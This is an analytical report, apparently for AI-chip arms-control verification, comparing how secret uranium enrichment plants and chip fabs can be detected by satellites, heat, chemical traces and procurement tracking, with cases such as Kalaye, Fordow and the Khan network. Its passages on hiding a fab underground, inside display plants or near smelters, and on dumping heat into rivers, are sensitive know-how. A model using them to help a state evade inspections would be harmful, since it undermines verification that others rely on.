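The table compares a centrifuge plant that could supply enough material for one or two bombs a year with a pilot fab and one phase of a commercial fab. All the fab figures are estimates. The commercial figures are based on typical industry values, while the pilot figures are engineering inferences and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| | Small centrifuge plant | Pilot fab (1,000 wafers a month) | Commercial phase (20,000 wafers a month) |
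|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area for the main machines | 500 m² (Habib) to 3,000 m² (Fordow, Iran Watch) | 5,000–10,000 m² | about 40,000 m² |
| Electrical load | 0.2 MW (Habib) to 3 MW (Levin and colleagues) | 10–25 MW | 50–100 MW |
| Power per m² of that floor | 160 W (Wood and colleagues) to 400 W (from Habib's figures) | about 2,000 W | 1,000–2,500 W |
| Water per day | up to 100 m³, for cooling (inferred from the load) | about 1,000 m³ | 5,000–10,000 m³ |
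| Cooling | small chillers or one cooling tower | several cooling towers | large banks of cooling towers |
| Fresh air | ordinary ventilation | 60–125 m³ a second | about 500 m³ a second |
| Main gas supply | a few cylinders of uranium hexafluoride a year | 2,000–5,000 m³ of nitrogen an hour | tens of thousands of m³ of nitrogen an hour |
| Regular deliveries | a few lorries a year for uranium | 3–8 tankers a day for nitrogen, unless made on site | dozens of lorries a day |
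| Operating staff | 160 to about 630 (Levin and colleagues) | 300–1,000 | 1,000–2,000 |

The floor areas of a large centrifuge plant and a small fab are within a factor of two, and thousands of ordinary factories and warehouses are bigger than either. Their staff numbers also overlap. They differ most clearly in power use and in everything that must flow continuously through the fab. Levin and colleagues calculated that a year's waste uranium from their plant, nearly all the uranium fed into it, would fit in three 10-ton cylinders. A pilot fab without its own nitrogen plant would need three tankers of nitrogen a day.

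### What satellites can see

Finding a building is much easier than working out what happens inside it. The main hall at Kangson, a site in North Korea, covers about 5,500 to 6,000 square metres, according to 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). The hall looked complete from the outside by January 2003 and was in full view of commercial satellites, but researchers did not publicly identify it as a suspected enrichment plant until 2018. The 38 North article disputed that identification, but the IAEA has since come to describe it as an enrichment facility.

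A fab would be easier to recognise than an enrichment plant because so much of its equipment stands outdoors. An analyst would look for a wide building with few windows and rows of exhaust stacks, next to a gas yard, a large water plant, cooling towers and a substation. Analysts could see more during construction, because the thick, closely supported floor is visible until the roof goes on. None of these features is unusual alone, but the combination rules out a warehouse or a car factory, and it has helped analysts follow the construction of fabs linked to Huawei.

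Display-panel factories have vast cleanrooms, gas yards and ultrapure water, as chip fabs do, and some solar-cell plants look similar. Satellite images wouldn't reveal an EUV scanner, because it is indoors and the megawatt it draws can't be distinguished within the plant's total power use. An analyst could reasonably conclude from the images that a building is a semiconductor or display plant, but not much more.

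Satellites can also measure heat. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, comparable to a food-service building, and conclude that infrared imaging cannot detect it. The old gaseous-diffusion plants used 10,000 watts per square metre. By the estimates above, a fab uses between 1,000 and 2,500. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, most of which leaves through the cooling towers, where an infrared sensor might detect it.

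But a warm cooling tower proves little. *Uranium Signatures*, a page on the website GlobalSecurity.org, calls heat a "nonspecific signature" that is most useful for seeing when a known plant starts up or shuts down. The same is true of fabs. Barnett and colleagues propose to verify the shutdown of particular fabs with satellite images and electricity monitoring, which should work well because a large fab's power draw falls by 50 megawatts or more when it stops running. Finding an unknown 20-megawatt fab is much harder in a country where thousands of industrial sites use that much power and a single steel furnace can use more.

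A plant can also send its heat somewhere other than the air. Wasil and colleagues list pumping heat into a large body of water as a way to evade remote sensing of data centres. *Uranium Signatures* gives a rise of about 0.1°C in a river as detectable from a distance. The rise is

temperature rise = heat / (4.2 MJ per m³ per °C × river flow)

so 20 megawatts would warm a river of about 50 cubic metres a second by that much. A medium-sized river would give the fab away, if anyone measured it, but one the size of the Yangtze would not. Habib's centrifuge plant would warm only a stream of about half a cubic metre a second by 0.1°C.

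The chips would be harder to cool than the fab. A hundred thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, about seven times as much as the pilot fab that could make them in two months. But a state could spread the chips over many sites, which it could not do with a production line.

Habib also examined whether a sensor outside a centrifuge plant could detect the magnetic field from its motors, which run on alternating current at a few thousand cycles a second. He calculated that a sensor could detect 1,000 centrifuges from 0.5 to 3 kilometres away if the motors were unshielded, but from no more than a few hundred metres if they had thick metal casings. A bigger plant could not be detected from much farther away. The motors are not in step with each other, so ten times as many produce a field only about three times as strong, and the field falls with the cube of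 the distance. The method could be used to check a suspicious building, but its range is too short for searching a country.

### Could a fab go underground?

An underground fab is physically possible, but it would be much harder to build than Fordow. The rest of this section is mostly engineering inference, because no one is known to have built an advanced fab underground.

A small leading-edge fab could fit underground. Norway built an ice-hockey arena inside a mountain at Gjøvik for the 1994 Winter Olympics, in a cavern 61 metres wide, 91 metres long and 25 metres high. Its floor of about 5,500 square metres is as large as the smallest plausible cleanroom, and it is high enough to fit the sub-fab below the cleanroom and the fans above it. The water plant, chillers and electrical equipment would need more caverns.

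Excavating an underground fab would be conspicuous. A cleanroom of 5,000 to 10,000 square metres, with 20 metres of height for all its storeys, would require removing 100,000 to 200,000 cubic metres of rock, not counting tunnels and utilities. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so removing it would take 10,000 to 20,000 lorry loads. Halls for Fordow's 3,000 centrifuges, if 6 metres high, would produce fewer than 2,000 loads. Analysts have tracked excavated rock, among other things, at Pickaxe Mountain. They would see it at an underground fab too, although they might mistake the site for a military base or a nuclear plant.

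Low vibration is one reason to build a fab underground. Engineers commonly specify that the floor under a lithography scanner must move no faster than about 6 micrometres a second, while people start to feel vibration at around 100. Solid rock far from roads is a good place to meet this limit. The builders would still have to isolate the fab's own pumps and fans, which shake the floor in any fab.

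Ventilating an underground pilot fab would be feasible but expensive. It would need 60 to 125 cubic metres of fresh air a second and would have to exhaust about as much. Long road tunnels and deep mines move more air than this. At a speed of 10 metres a second, the flow would need about 6 to 12 square metres of intake and a similar area of exhaust. Openings that large could be found and, as at Fordow, bombed.

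An underground fab would also have to get rid of its heat. Rock conducts heat too poorly to absorb 20 megawatts for long, so the fab would have to pump hot water to cooling towers or a river. The Soviet Union removed far more heat than this at Krasnoyarsk-26, where it ran three plutonium reactors inside a mountain and cooled them with water from the Yenisei. With a suitable river, an underground plant can therefore get rid of more heat than any fab produces.

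Dangerous gases are probably the best reason not to build a fab underground. Fabs use arsine, which is toxic at a few parts per million, and silane, which can catch fire on contact with air. EUV scanners also need a flow of hydrogen, which can explode. A surface fab keeps dangerous gases in separate rooms, often with walls that give way outwards in an explosion, and its staff can quickly reach the open air. Underground, a leak could spread through the tunnels, and the staff would have fewer ways out. A government might accept that danger to its workers, but a serious fire would also destroy machines that it could not easily replace.

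An underground fab would hide the building and the gas yard from satellites. The fab would still need a power line, deliveries, ventilation and cooling, and the digging would add years to construction. Being underground would protect the fab from attack better than it would keep it secret. Protection from attack was also part of the appeal of Fordow's underground site.

### Could a fab go inside another factory?

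Using an existing industrial building would avoid the digging, but few would be suitable. Vibration guidelines allow a workshop floor to move at about 800 micrometres a second, more than a hundred times the limit for a scanner, so the state would have to pour a new, isolated foundation and build a fab inside the shell. The shell would have to be tall enough for the extra storeys, and the new stacks, tanks and cooling towers would have to look normal beside it. At a former steelworks or chemical plant, the power and gases could seem normal, but the ultrapure water and clean air might not.

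Another cleanroom factory would be a much better place to hide a fab. A display plant or a mature-node fab already has the right kind of floor, nitrogen, pure water, exhaust treatment and thousands of employees who know how to work in a cleanroom. A pilot line of 5,000 to 10,000 square metres could occupy part of one hall. If the site already drew 100 megawatts, the line would add 10 to 25, which an expansion of the legal business could explain. EUV scanners would still need unusual ceiling height and cranes, but most of the work to provide them would be indoors.

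Satellites would be nearly useless against this arrangement, because everything they could see would have an innocent explanation. Inspectors inside the building would have a far better chance, because they could compare the halls with the declared design, compare electricity and nitrogen use with the declared output, and look for a machine the size of a bus. An agreement would need to give them access to display plants and mature-node fabs as well as the few factories that openly make AI chips.

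## Chemical and particle traces

When satellite images leave doubt about a suspected enrichment plant, inspectors can often settle the question by wiping surfaces with cotton, because enrichment leaves uranium dust with a mix of isotopes that does not occur in nature. A fab releases far more material than a centrifuge plant, but nearly all of it is chemicals that other factories also release.

### How swipe sampling works

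Every industrial process lets minute traces of material escape, and even the best filters only reduce the amount, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), one of the last reports from a research office that served the US Congress. When uranium hexafluoride leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air:

UF₆ + 2 H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4 HF

The uranium ends up in uranyl fluoride (UO₂F₂), a solid that forms particles up to a couple of micrometres across. These particles settle on floors, pipes and ledges.

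An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth 10 centimetres square, which picks up millions of dust particles, according to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*. The cloth holds too little uranium for its radioactivity to be detected, so samples are easy to send to a laboratory, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

The laboratory finds the uranium particles and examines them one at a time in a mass spectrometer. A beam of ions knocks atoms off the particle, and a magnet bends the paths of the lighter ones more sharply, so detectors can count the two isotopes separately. Ignoring traces of other isotopes, the result is

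enrichment = N₂₃₅ / (N₂₃₅ + N₂₃₈)

Natural uranium contains one atom of uranium-235 for about every 138 of uranium-238, while uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains three for every two. A particle one micrometre across holds roughly six billion uranium atoms. Even if the uranium is natural, more than 40 million of them are uranium-235, which is enough to count.

Laboratories can also measure all the uranium on a cloth together, which is called bulk analysis. The IAEA typically sends out samples for both bulk and particle analysis. Bulk analysis is cheaper but can hide a small amount of highly enriched uranium. If one particle in a thousand is 90 per cent enriched and the rest are natural, the average is about 0.8 per cent, which looks like barely enriched uranium. Particle analysis would find the 90 per cent particle, but it is slow. *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles*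 (Chasse, 2025) reports on a faster method from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

Inspectors first used swipes in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, at a bombed site where they could not take conventional samples. They wiped the wreckage with cotton towels and found uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched, according to the IAEA. Iraq had spent the month before the inspections removing equipment and inventing explanations for what remained. The Office of Technology Assessment says the samples played a key part in disproving those explanations.

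### Kalaye Electric, 2003

Iran developed centrifuges at a workshop belonging to Kalaye Electric, a company in Tehran. In February 2003, Iran admitted that the workshop had made centrifuge parts but denied testing them with uranium there or anywhere else.

The IAEA's November 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, records that in March Iranian officials refused to let inspectors into one of the buildings, saying that it was a store and that they had no keys. They did not allow sampling until August, and by then Iran had altered the premises considerably. The officials said they were turning a storage building into a laboratory. An August IAEA report with the same title warned that the alterations might make the samples less accurate.

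The samples nevertheless contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, which did not match anything Iran had declared. The agency gave Iran the results on 16 September. In a letter dated 21 October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium hexafluoride. It said the tests took place between 1999 and 2002 and reached an enrichment of 1.2 per cent. The tests used 1.9 kg of the gas, which Iran had previously said might have leaked through faulty valves.

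The renovation did not remove the evidence, but the evidence was hard to interpret. Iran said that the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported centrifuge parts. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA later concluded that most of them had indeed come on parts from Pakistan, but could not establish where the others came from. Most of the highly enriched uranium at Kalaye had therefore been enriched in another country. The agency had other reasons to doubt Iran's account. Some of the gas was missing, and IAEA centrifuge experts had judged that Iran could not have developed its machines without testing them on uranium.

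### Fordow, 2023

By January 2023, Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, in two linked cascades of an advanced centrifuge called the IR-6. Inspectors who arrived without notice on 21 January found that Iran had connected the cascades in a substantially different way from the one it had declared. The next day, inspectors took samples at the plant's product sampling point. Some of the particles contained up to 83.7 per cent uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

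Iran replied on 20 February that there may have been "unintended fluctuations in enrichment levels". It said these could have happened in November 2022, when it began making uranium enriched to 60 per cent at the plant, or during the replacement of a feed cylinder. Inspectors then sampled the cylinder that had collected the product since November and found its contents were enriched to no more than 60 per cent.

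The two measurements are compatible because a particle has the enrichment the gas had when it escaped, while the cylinder held a mixture of three months' output. Enrichment at the top of a cascade rises when operators draw off product too slowly, so a short spike is physically plausible.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2023) questioned Iran's explanation. The institute argued that Iran should have reported this fluctuation, as it had reported earlier ones at its pilot plant. If Iran really did not know, the institute wrote, it was running the cascades dangerously, with too little attention to the risk of an accidental chain reaction. The IAEA reported in May 2023 that the information Iran supplied did not contradict its explanation, and that the agency had no further questions for the time being.

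The swipe samples from Fordow revealed a deviation too small or too brief to show up in the product cylinder, but they could not show whether it was deliberate.

### Looking for a plant from outside

Inspectors already knew the locations of Kalaye and Fordow and were able to enter both. Iran's refusal to grant access delayed the first results by five months. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors found particles of man-made uranium at three places that Iran had not declared (IAEA, 2023). But in February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the agreement that gave inspectors wider access, and for the next two years the agency could not visit any site in Iran under that agreement.

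Inspectors without access to a plant have to look for uranium in the open air, and centrifuge plants release very little of it. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, explains that most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly lets air in rather than uranium out. He knew of no public method that could detect or identify a centrifuge plant from more than a few kilometres away.

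Kemp therefore suggested looking for the conversion plant that makes the hexafluoride, because its pipes run above atmospheric pressure. Using the leak rate of an American plant from the 1960s, about a quarter of a gram of uranium for every kilogram processed, he estimated that a plant supplying enough gas for one bomb a year would release about 10 grams of hexafluoride a day. Isotope ratios would not distinguish this uranium from the uranium in ordinary dust, because both are natural. An analyst would have to look for uranyl fluoride, which does not occur naturally.

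Kemp then simulated how the plume would spread from a site in Texas in January 2003. At 200 to 300 kilometres, in air as dusty as a large city's, uranyl fluoride would make up about one part per billion of the dust on a filter. Many instruments can detect substances at that level, but Kemp could not find one certain to work for uranyl fluoride in such a mixed sample. His estimate also relies on the leak rate of a single old plant and assumes that no legal conversion plants are nearby.

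In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment was fairly hopeful that new technology would help locate undeclared sites, although it expected wide-area air monitoring to be very expensive and thought monitoring rivers was more practical. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that nobody had deployed a robust system. He blamed cost, the limits of detectors, uncertainty about the signals and simple countermeasures. Because of the countermeasures, he expected that long-term verification would have to rely on other methods. Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016), in *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, likewise concluded that the weak physical signatures of centrifuge plants limit what remote sensing can do.

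### What a fab releases

A fab uses reactive chemicals at almost every step, and much of what goes in comes out as exhaust or wastewater.

Fluorine is the most useful element to follow. Etching machines turn gases such as carbon tetrafluoride (CF₄) into a plasma, which releases fluorine atoms that etch the wafer. Some of the gas passes through unchanged, and some of the fragments recombine into CF₄ on the way out. Deposition machines coat their own walls as well as the wafer, so fabs clean them with fluorine from nitrogen trifluoride (NF₃). Wet scrubbers remove acidic gases from the exhaust, which moves much of the fluorine into the wastewater. The wastewater also contains hydrofluoric acid, which fabs use to strip oxide from wafers.

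| Release | Use in a fab | Other common sources |
|---|---|---|
| CF₄ and C₂F₆ | plasma etching, some chamber cleaning | aluminium and rare-earth smelting, display panels, solar cells |
| NF₃ | cleaning deposition chambers | display panels, solar cells, plants that make NF₃ |
| Fluoride in water | hydrofluoric acid, exhaust scrubbers | fertiliser, glass, steel and aluminium works |
| Solvents | resist, drying wafers | paint, printing, pharmaceuticals |
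| TMAH | developing resist | display panels, other electronics |
| Hydrogen | EUV light source, heat treatment | refineries, ammonia and chemical plants |
| Tin | EUV light source, some EUV resists | solder, metal plating, glass |

TMAH (tetramethylammonium hydroxide), the usual developer, is more distinctive than fluoride because few industries outside electronics use it in bulk. But display factories also use large amounts, and bacteria in a treatment plant can break it down before the water leaves the site.

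Fluoride from a fab would be hard to detect in a river. Suppose a pilot fab discharges 1,000 cubic metres of water a day containing 10 milligrams of fluoride per litre, a typical legal limit. In a river flowing at 50 cubic metres a second, this would raise the fluoride concentration by about 2 micrograms per litre, and many rivers naturally contain 100 or more. An inspector would have to sample the fab's drain, which would require knowing where the fab was.

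### What measurements of the air can resolve

CF₄, C₂F₆ and NF₃ are powerful greenhouse gases that last for centuries or longer, so climate scientists already measure them. One of the most useful stations for East Asia is Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, where winds bring air from China, Korea and Japan. An instrument there measures the gases every couple of hours. When a concentration rises above the background, researchers use weather data to work out where the air has been, then calculate which map of emissions would best reproduce all the peaks.

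Arnold, Manning and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse modelling of CF4 and NF3 emissions in East Asia*, applied this method to measurements from 2008 to 2015. They estimated that South Korea emitted 360 ± 110 tonnes of CF₄ and 600 ± 70 tonnes of NF₃ in 2015. Their CF₄ estimate for China, much of which lies farther from the station, was 4,300 ± 2,700 tonnes. They could identify industrial regions in South Korea as hotspots, but not individual factories.

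A pilot fab's emissions are far smaller than these margins of error. The 2006 guidelines that governments use for national greenhouse-gas inventories give a default of 0.9 kg of CF₄ per square metre of silicon if the exhaust is untreated. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month processes about 850 square metres a year, so it would emit about 0.8 tonnes a year. The default predates current processes, which have many more etching steps, so the true figure could be several times higher. Even at 3 tonnes, the fab would account for less than 1 per cent of South Korea's CF₄ emissions and less than 0.1 per cent of China's.

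Most fabs also treat their exhaust with abatement units, which burn the gases or break them up in a plasma. A good unit destroys well over 90 per cent of the gas it treats. CF₄ is the hardest to destroy because its carbon–fluorine bonds are strong. Outsiders can't be sure how well a given fab's units work. Kim, Thompson and colleagues (2021), in *Emissions of Tetrafluoromethane (CF4) and Hexafluoroethane (C2F6) From East Asia*, found that emissions from Japan and South Korea were well above what industry and government figures implied. They suggested that chipmakers in the two countries overestimate how well their abatement works.

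This is partly encouraging for verification, because the researchers detected a discrepancy in official figures without entering a factory. But a discrepancy that large, with a plausible innocent cause, would also mask the emissions of a small secret fab. In China, the main source of confusion is aluminium smelting. Smelters emit CF₄ and C₂F₆ when the chemistry in their cells is briefly disrupted, and Kim and colleagues attribute most of China's emissions of the two gases to them. Smelters do not emit NF₃, so air containing both NF₃ and CF₄ is a better sign of an electronics factory, though that factory could as easily make displays as chips.

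Sensors closer to the fab would detect its emissions much more easily. The table gives rough estimates of how much emitting 0.8 tonnes of CF₄ a year would raise the gas's concentration directly downwind, in a steady breeze of 5 metres a second. The background concentration is about 90 parts per trillion, and the best instruments can measure a change of a few tenths of a part per trillion.

| Distance from the fab | Added CF₄, untreated exhaust | Added CF₄, 95 per cent destroyed |
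|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 200 parts per trillion | 10 parts per trillion |
| 10 km | 6 | 0.3 |
| 100 km | 0.1 | less than 0.01 |

A good instrument could therefore detect a small fab from tens of kilometres away if the exhaust were untreated, and from about 10 kilometres with ordinary abatement. Both distances are farther than any method Kemp knew of could detect a centrifuge plant. But they require clean air upwind, and a state hiding a fab could put it next to a smelter or a display factory.

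The range is also too short for searching a large country. Placing an instrument every 20 kilometres across China would take about 24,000 of them, and many would be upwind of the fab for days at a time. It would be more practical to carry one instrument by van or aircraft around a few dozen suspicious sites. Such a survey would need satellites or other intelligence to choose the sites, and the government's permission to enter the country.

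### Leading-edge, mature or AI

No gas that sensors could detect at a distance distinguishes a leading-edge fab from a mature one. Both etch with fluorinated gases, clean with NF₃ and develop with TMAH. An advanced wafer goes through more steps and so needs more gas, but outsiders can only measure the total, and a given amount of CF₄ might come from a few advanced wafers or many simple ones. Even if outsiders knew the exact number of wafers, high gas use per wafer would be weak evidence of a leading-edge fab, because flash memory factories also use a lot of fluorinated gas per wafer to etch very deep holes.

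Hydrogen and tin look more promising, because they come from the EUV scanner, which mature fabs don't have. The scanner's light source fires about 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each around 25 micrometres across, or roughly 250 grams a day. Hydrogen flows past the mirrors to keep them clean, turning stray tin into a gas that the pumps can remove.

Almost all of the tin stays in the machine or its traps, and fabs usually burn the waste hydrogen, which turns it into water. Any traces that got out would be indistinguishable from the emissions of other industries. Inspectors could swipe for tin inside the building, but solder also contains tin, and many chip plants put solder on finished wafers. An inspector close enough to the scanner to take a useful swipe could also see the scanner itself.

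Some other elements would help date a process. Chipmakers began putting hafnium in transistors at about the 45 nm generation, and many later added cobalt to the wiring. Swipes or sludge from the waste-water plant might contain both. Hafnium would rule out the oldest processes, but 28 nm fabs use it too. Cobalt is stronger evidence of a recent process, although battery and plating works also use it. None of these elements would reliably distinguish 7 nm from 5 nm, and a fab can reach the 7 nm class without EUV and its tin source.

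An outsider cannot tell from a fab's exhaust whether it makes AI chips or phone chips, because the same machines, gases and resists can make both. The chips differ in the pattern on the masks, the plates that carry the design for each layer, and an outsider cannot infer that pattern from the exhaust. To find out which chip a fab makes, inspectors would have to examine the masks or the chips themselves.

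### Sensitivity and specificity

Chemical methods perform differently on sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that a test detects a plant that is there, and specificity is the chance that it gives no alarm where there is none.

For an enrichment plant, the sensitivity of detection depends almost entirely on access. Swipes taken inside a building can find a few particles even after a renovation, while sensors a few kilometres away would probably miss the same plant. On sensitivity alone, a fab is easier to detect from a distance, because it has to exhaust large volumes of air and its gases persist.

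Enrichment is far easier to identify than chipmaking because its traces are more specific. Particles of highly enriched uranium have no natural source and almost no civilian one. False alarms come mainly from contaminated equipment, and at Kalaye investigators could trace the contamination to its source. Fluorinated gases, by contrast, have thousands of legal sources. If a country had 500 legal factories that emit NF₃ and one secret fab, a perfect detector would find 501 plumes but could not show which came from the secret fab.

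An agreement could make up for some of this by requiring states to declare every factory that uses these gases in bulk, including display and solar plants. A plume from an undeclared site would then be good grounds for an inspection. Declarations would not help inspectors find a secret chip line inside a declared display factory, where they would expect to find NF₃, fluoride and TMAH.

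## How centrifuge parts were bought in secret

A state has to acquire parts for a plant, often years before the plant can run, so its purchases can expose the project before there is a building to photograph or dust to sample. The best-documented case is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who bought centrifuge parts for Pakistan's bomb programme and later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. He operated for nearly thirty years before anyone stopped him.

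### From the Netherlands to Dubai

In the early 1970s, Khan worked for a contractor to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland. The company was the Dutch partner in Urenco, which British, Dutch and German companies had founded in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and Pakistan began looking for a way to match it. In 1975, Khan stole centrifuge designs and information about suppliers, according to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). The supplier information was probably as useful as the designs, because Pakistan could approach companies that already knew how to make the parts.

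Much of the public record of Khan's later business comes from a Malaysian police report, available from Iran Watch as *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004). The report relies heavily on statements by B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who was Khan's middleman and had good reason to play down his own role. The factory under investigation also belonged to a company controlled by the Malaysian prime minister's son, as CBS News reported at the time. The report's conclusions about who knew what therefore deserve some caution.

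Tahir took over his family's trading company in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. He came to know Khan and the European middlemen who bought for him. Tahir described a network of engineers and traders from Germany, Switzerland, Turkey and Britain, with no real hierarchy. Some had known Khan since his time in the Netherlands. Some of their suppliers guessed what the parts were for, but others had no idea, because similar parts are used in oil-drilling and water-treatment equipment.

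The network first bought for Pakistan and later sold to other countries. Tahir said that in 1994 or 1995 he sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran through Dubai, and that an Iranian paid about $3 million for them in cash, brought in two briefcases. Around 2000, North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023). Much of this trade passed through Dubai, so a manufacturer's records showed only a sale to a trading company there.

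### The Libyan order

Libyan officials met Khan in Istanbul in 1997 and asked him for centrifuges. Earlier customers had mostly bought drawings and second-hand machines, but Libya wanted a complete plant. It ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges of a fairly advanced design, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*. RUSI estimates that the order came to about a million parts, or 100 per machine. Khan could not take that many from Pakistan's programme, so his network had to find factories to make them.

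The Khan network chose each workshop according to the type of part, Dawn reported. Tahir at first planned to make some of the parts in Turkey, but in 2001 he took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a company near Kuala Lumpur with about 30 permanent staff. SCOPE normally made parts for cars and the oil and gas industry. A Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, joined it as a consultant in April 2002 and set up the machine tools.

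SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal dealer and turned it into 14 types of part. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time. Between December 2002 and August 2003, the company sent the parts to Dubai in four shipments. Its staff thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

Libya also planned its own workshop to make parts it could not get abroad. The network supplied machines for it from Spain and Italy, and seven or eight Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn to use one of them.

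American intelligence was watching SCOPE's fourth shipment. According to OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which appears to summarise a newspaper report, the CIA had penetrated the factory, and satellites followed five containers to Dubai, where workers moved them to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. On 4 October 2003, the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy. By one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted, and US military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse.

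The police list nine types of part from those containers, 25,442 pieces in all. There were exactly 2,208 each of three types, including the casings. This suggests that each machine used one of each, so the shipment probably held casings for a little over a fifth of the plant. It contained no rotating parts, which are the hardest to make, and the police said that SCOPE could not have made them.

In December 2003, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, publicly gave up his nuclear weapons programme. Khan confessed on Pakistani television early the next year.

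### Why so few people noticed

Most of the parts looked ordinary. Malaysia's nuclear experts could not confirm from police photographs that the seized parts came from a centrifuge. The country's Atomic Energy Licensing Board wrote that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". The board said it would need to know most of the assembly they belonged to in order to identify them. The network had divided the order among several workshops, so none of them had that information either.

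Much of the trade was also legal where it took place. Export controls apply to goods that meet a listed specification, and the police said SCOPE's aluminium was not a controlled item. Malaysian law did not cover the finished parts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to account for nuclear material, but not for machine parts. Malaysia had not yet signed the Additional Protocol, which requires reports on some specialised equipment. The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law, and pointed out that most of the middlemen came from European countries with stricter rules.

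Few people were looking for orders for centrifuge parts. At a Wilson Center event, the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis argued that until the mid-1990s most Western experts thought centrifuges were too complex for developing countries to build. An official who believed this would probably not have worried about an odd order for aluminium.

### How outsiders found out, and when they acted

Some of the earliest warnings came from suppliers. In 1978, reportedly after a tip from a rival supplier, a British MP asked in Parliament about an order from Pakistan for electrical equipment of a kind used in British centrifuge plants. Britain then tightened its export controls.

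Intelligence services later recruited people inside the network. RUSI writes that they had moles there by the time of the seizure, and Tinner told Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about the Libyan shipment. Such an informant can reveal the connection between orders that look harmless individually, which a customs officer cannot see. Dealing with Khan also drew attention to his customers. According to Kemp's chapter, a US commission on intelligence found in 2005 that a "disproportionately large volume" of American intelligence on Libya's programme concerned its purchases. American agencies knew little or nothing about what was happening inside Libya.

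The seizure at Taranto led to a police raid near Johannesburg in September 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. Police found trunks full of designs and a videotape showing how Khan's enrichment laboratory in Pakistan worked. The discovery of this South African branch of the network led to the arrests of four people in business and engineering.

The seizure was far from complete. Tahir claimed that aluminium castings from a Turkish supplier were on the same ship and went on to Libya untouched. He also claimed that nobody stopped the electrical equipment he sent through Dubai two weeks later. If he was telling the truth, the intelligence services either knew much less about the other suppliers than about SCOPE or decided to let those goods through.

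Intelligence services knew about Khan long before they moved against him. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in the 1970s, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan in 1975 because it wanted to watch him. By public accounts, British intelligence had evidence linking Khan to Libya by the spring of 2000, and knew by the summer of 2002 that he was making parts in Malaysia. The seizure came more than a year later, after three of SCOPE's four shipments had left for Dubai without interference. The CIA and MI6 did not approach the Malaysian police until 10 November 2003, five weeks after the seizure.

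There was a case for waiting, because an early arrest would have removed one trader but warned the others, and it might have exposed an informant. RUSI notes that the captured parts gave the United States and Britain proof they could show other governments while protecting some of their sources. Sokolski, who edited the volume that contains Kemp's chapter, is more critical in its introduction, where he writes that the United States "sat on intelligence" about Khan and treats this as part of a habit of ignoring inconvenient evidence about proliferation.

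Acting early did not always stop a programme. Western governments learned of Pakistan's programme in its first years and used export controls to slow it down, but Pakistan still built nuclear weapons.

### Iraq and Iran

Iraq relied more on foreign engineers than on a middleman who offered a complete plant. According to exportcontrols.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports*, the leaders of its centrifuge programme concluded in the late 1980s that they needed foreign help and planned their purchases around it. Experienced German engineers advised them. Kemp considers this advice technically sound, but he does not say the same of most of what Khan sold.

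Iran started with Khan's designs and parts and then learned to make its own centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*. RUSI counts at least ten models since then. Iran still bought materials and equipment abroad, but once it could make its own centrifuges, breaking up Khan's network could no longer end its programme.

### Could a state do without the purchases?

Kemp argues that the attention to Khan has misled governments about how centrifuges spread. In his 2014 article, he writes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. If so, a state can avoid most of the purchases that exposed Libya.

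His evidence is a history of 20 countries that acquired centrifuges. Seventeen began with small, simple machines that export controls do little to restrict, and 14 developed them without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. (Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* gives 13 instead of 14.) Most of these programmes drew on the work of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer whom the Soviet Union captured in the Second World War and put to work on centrifuges. After his release, he reproduced the Soviet design in the United States, and the US government published his reports between 1958 and 1960.

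The programmes were small. The American and British ones each had no more than 15 technical staff, and both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's began with three people, never had more than six, and took almost six years. The programmes with known dates took 25 months on average. Kemp estimates that the centrifuges for a plant making enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost less than $10 million. Libya paid $100 million according to the CIA and $200 million according to the Libyans, but that also covered uranium gas, a weapon design and a larger plant with better machines.

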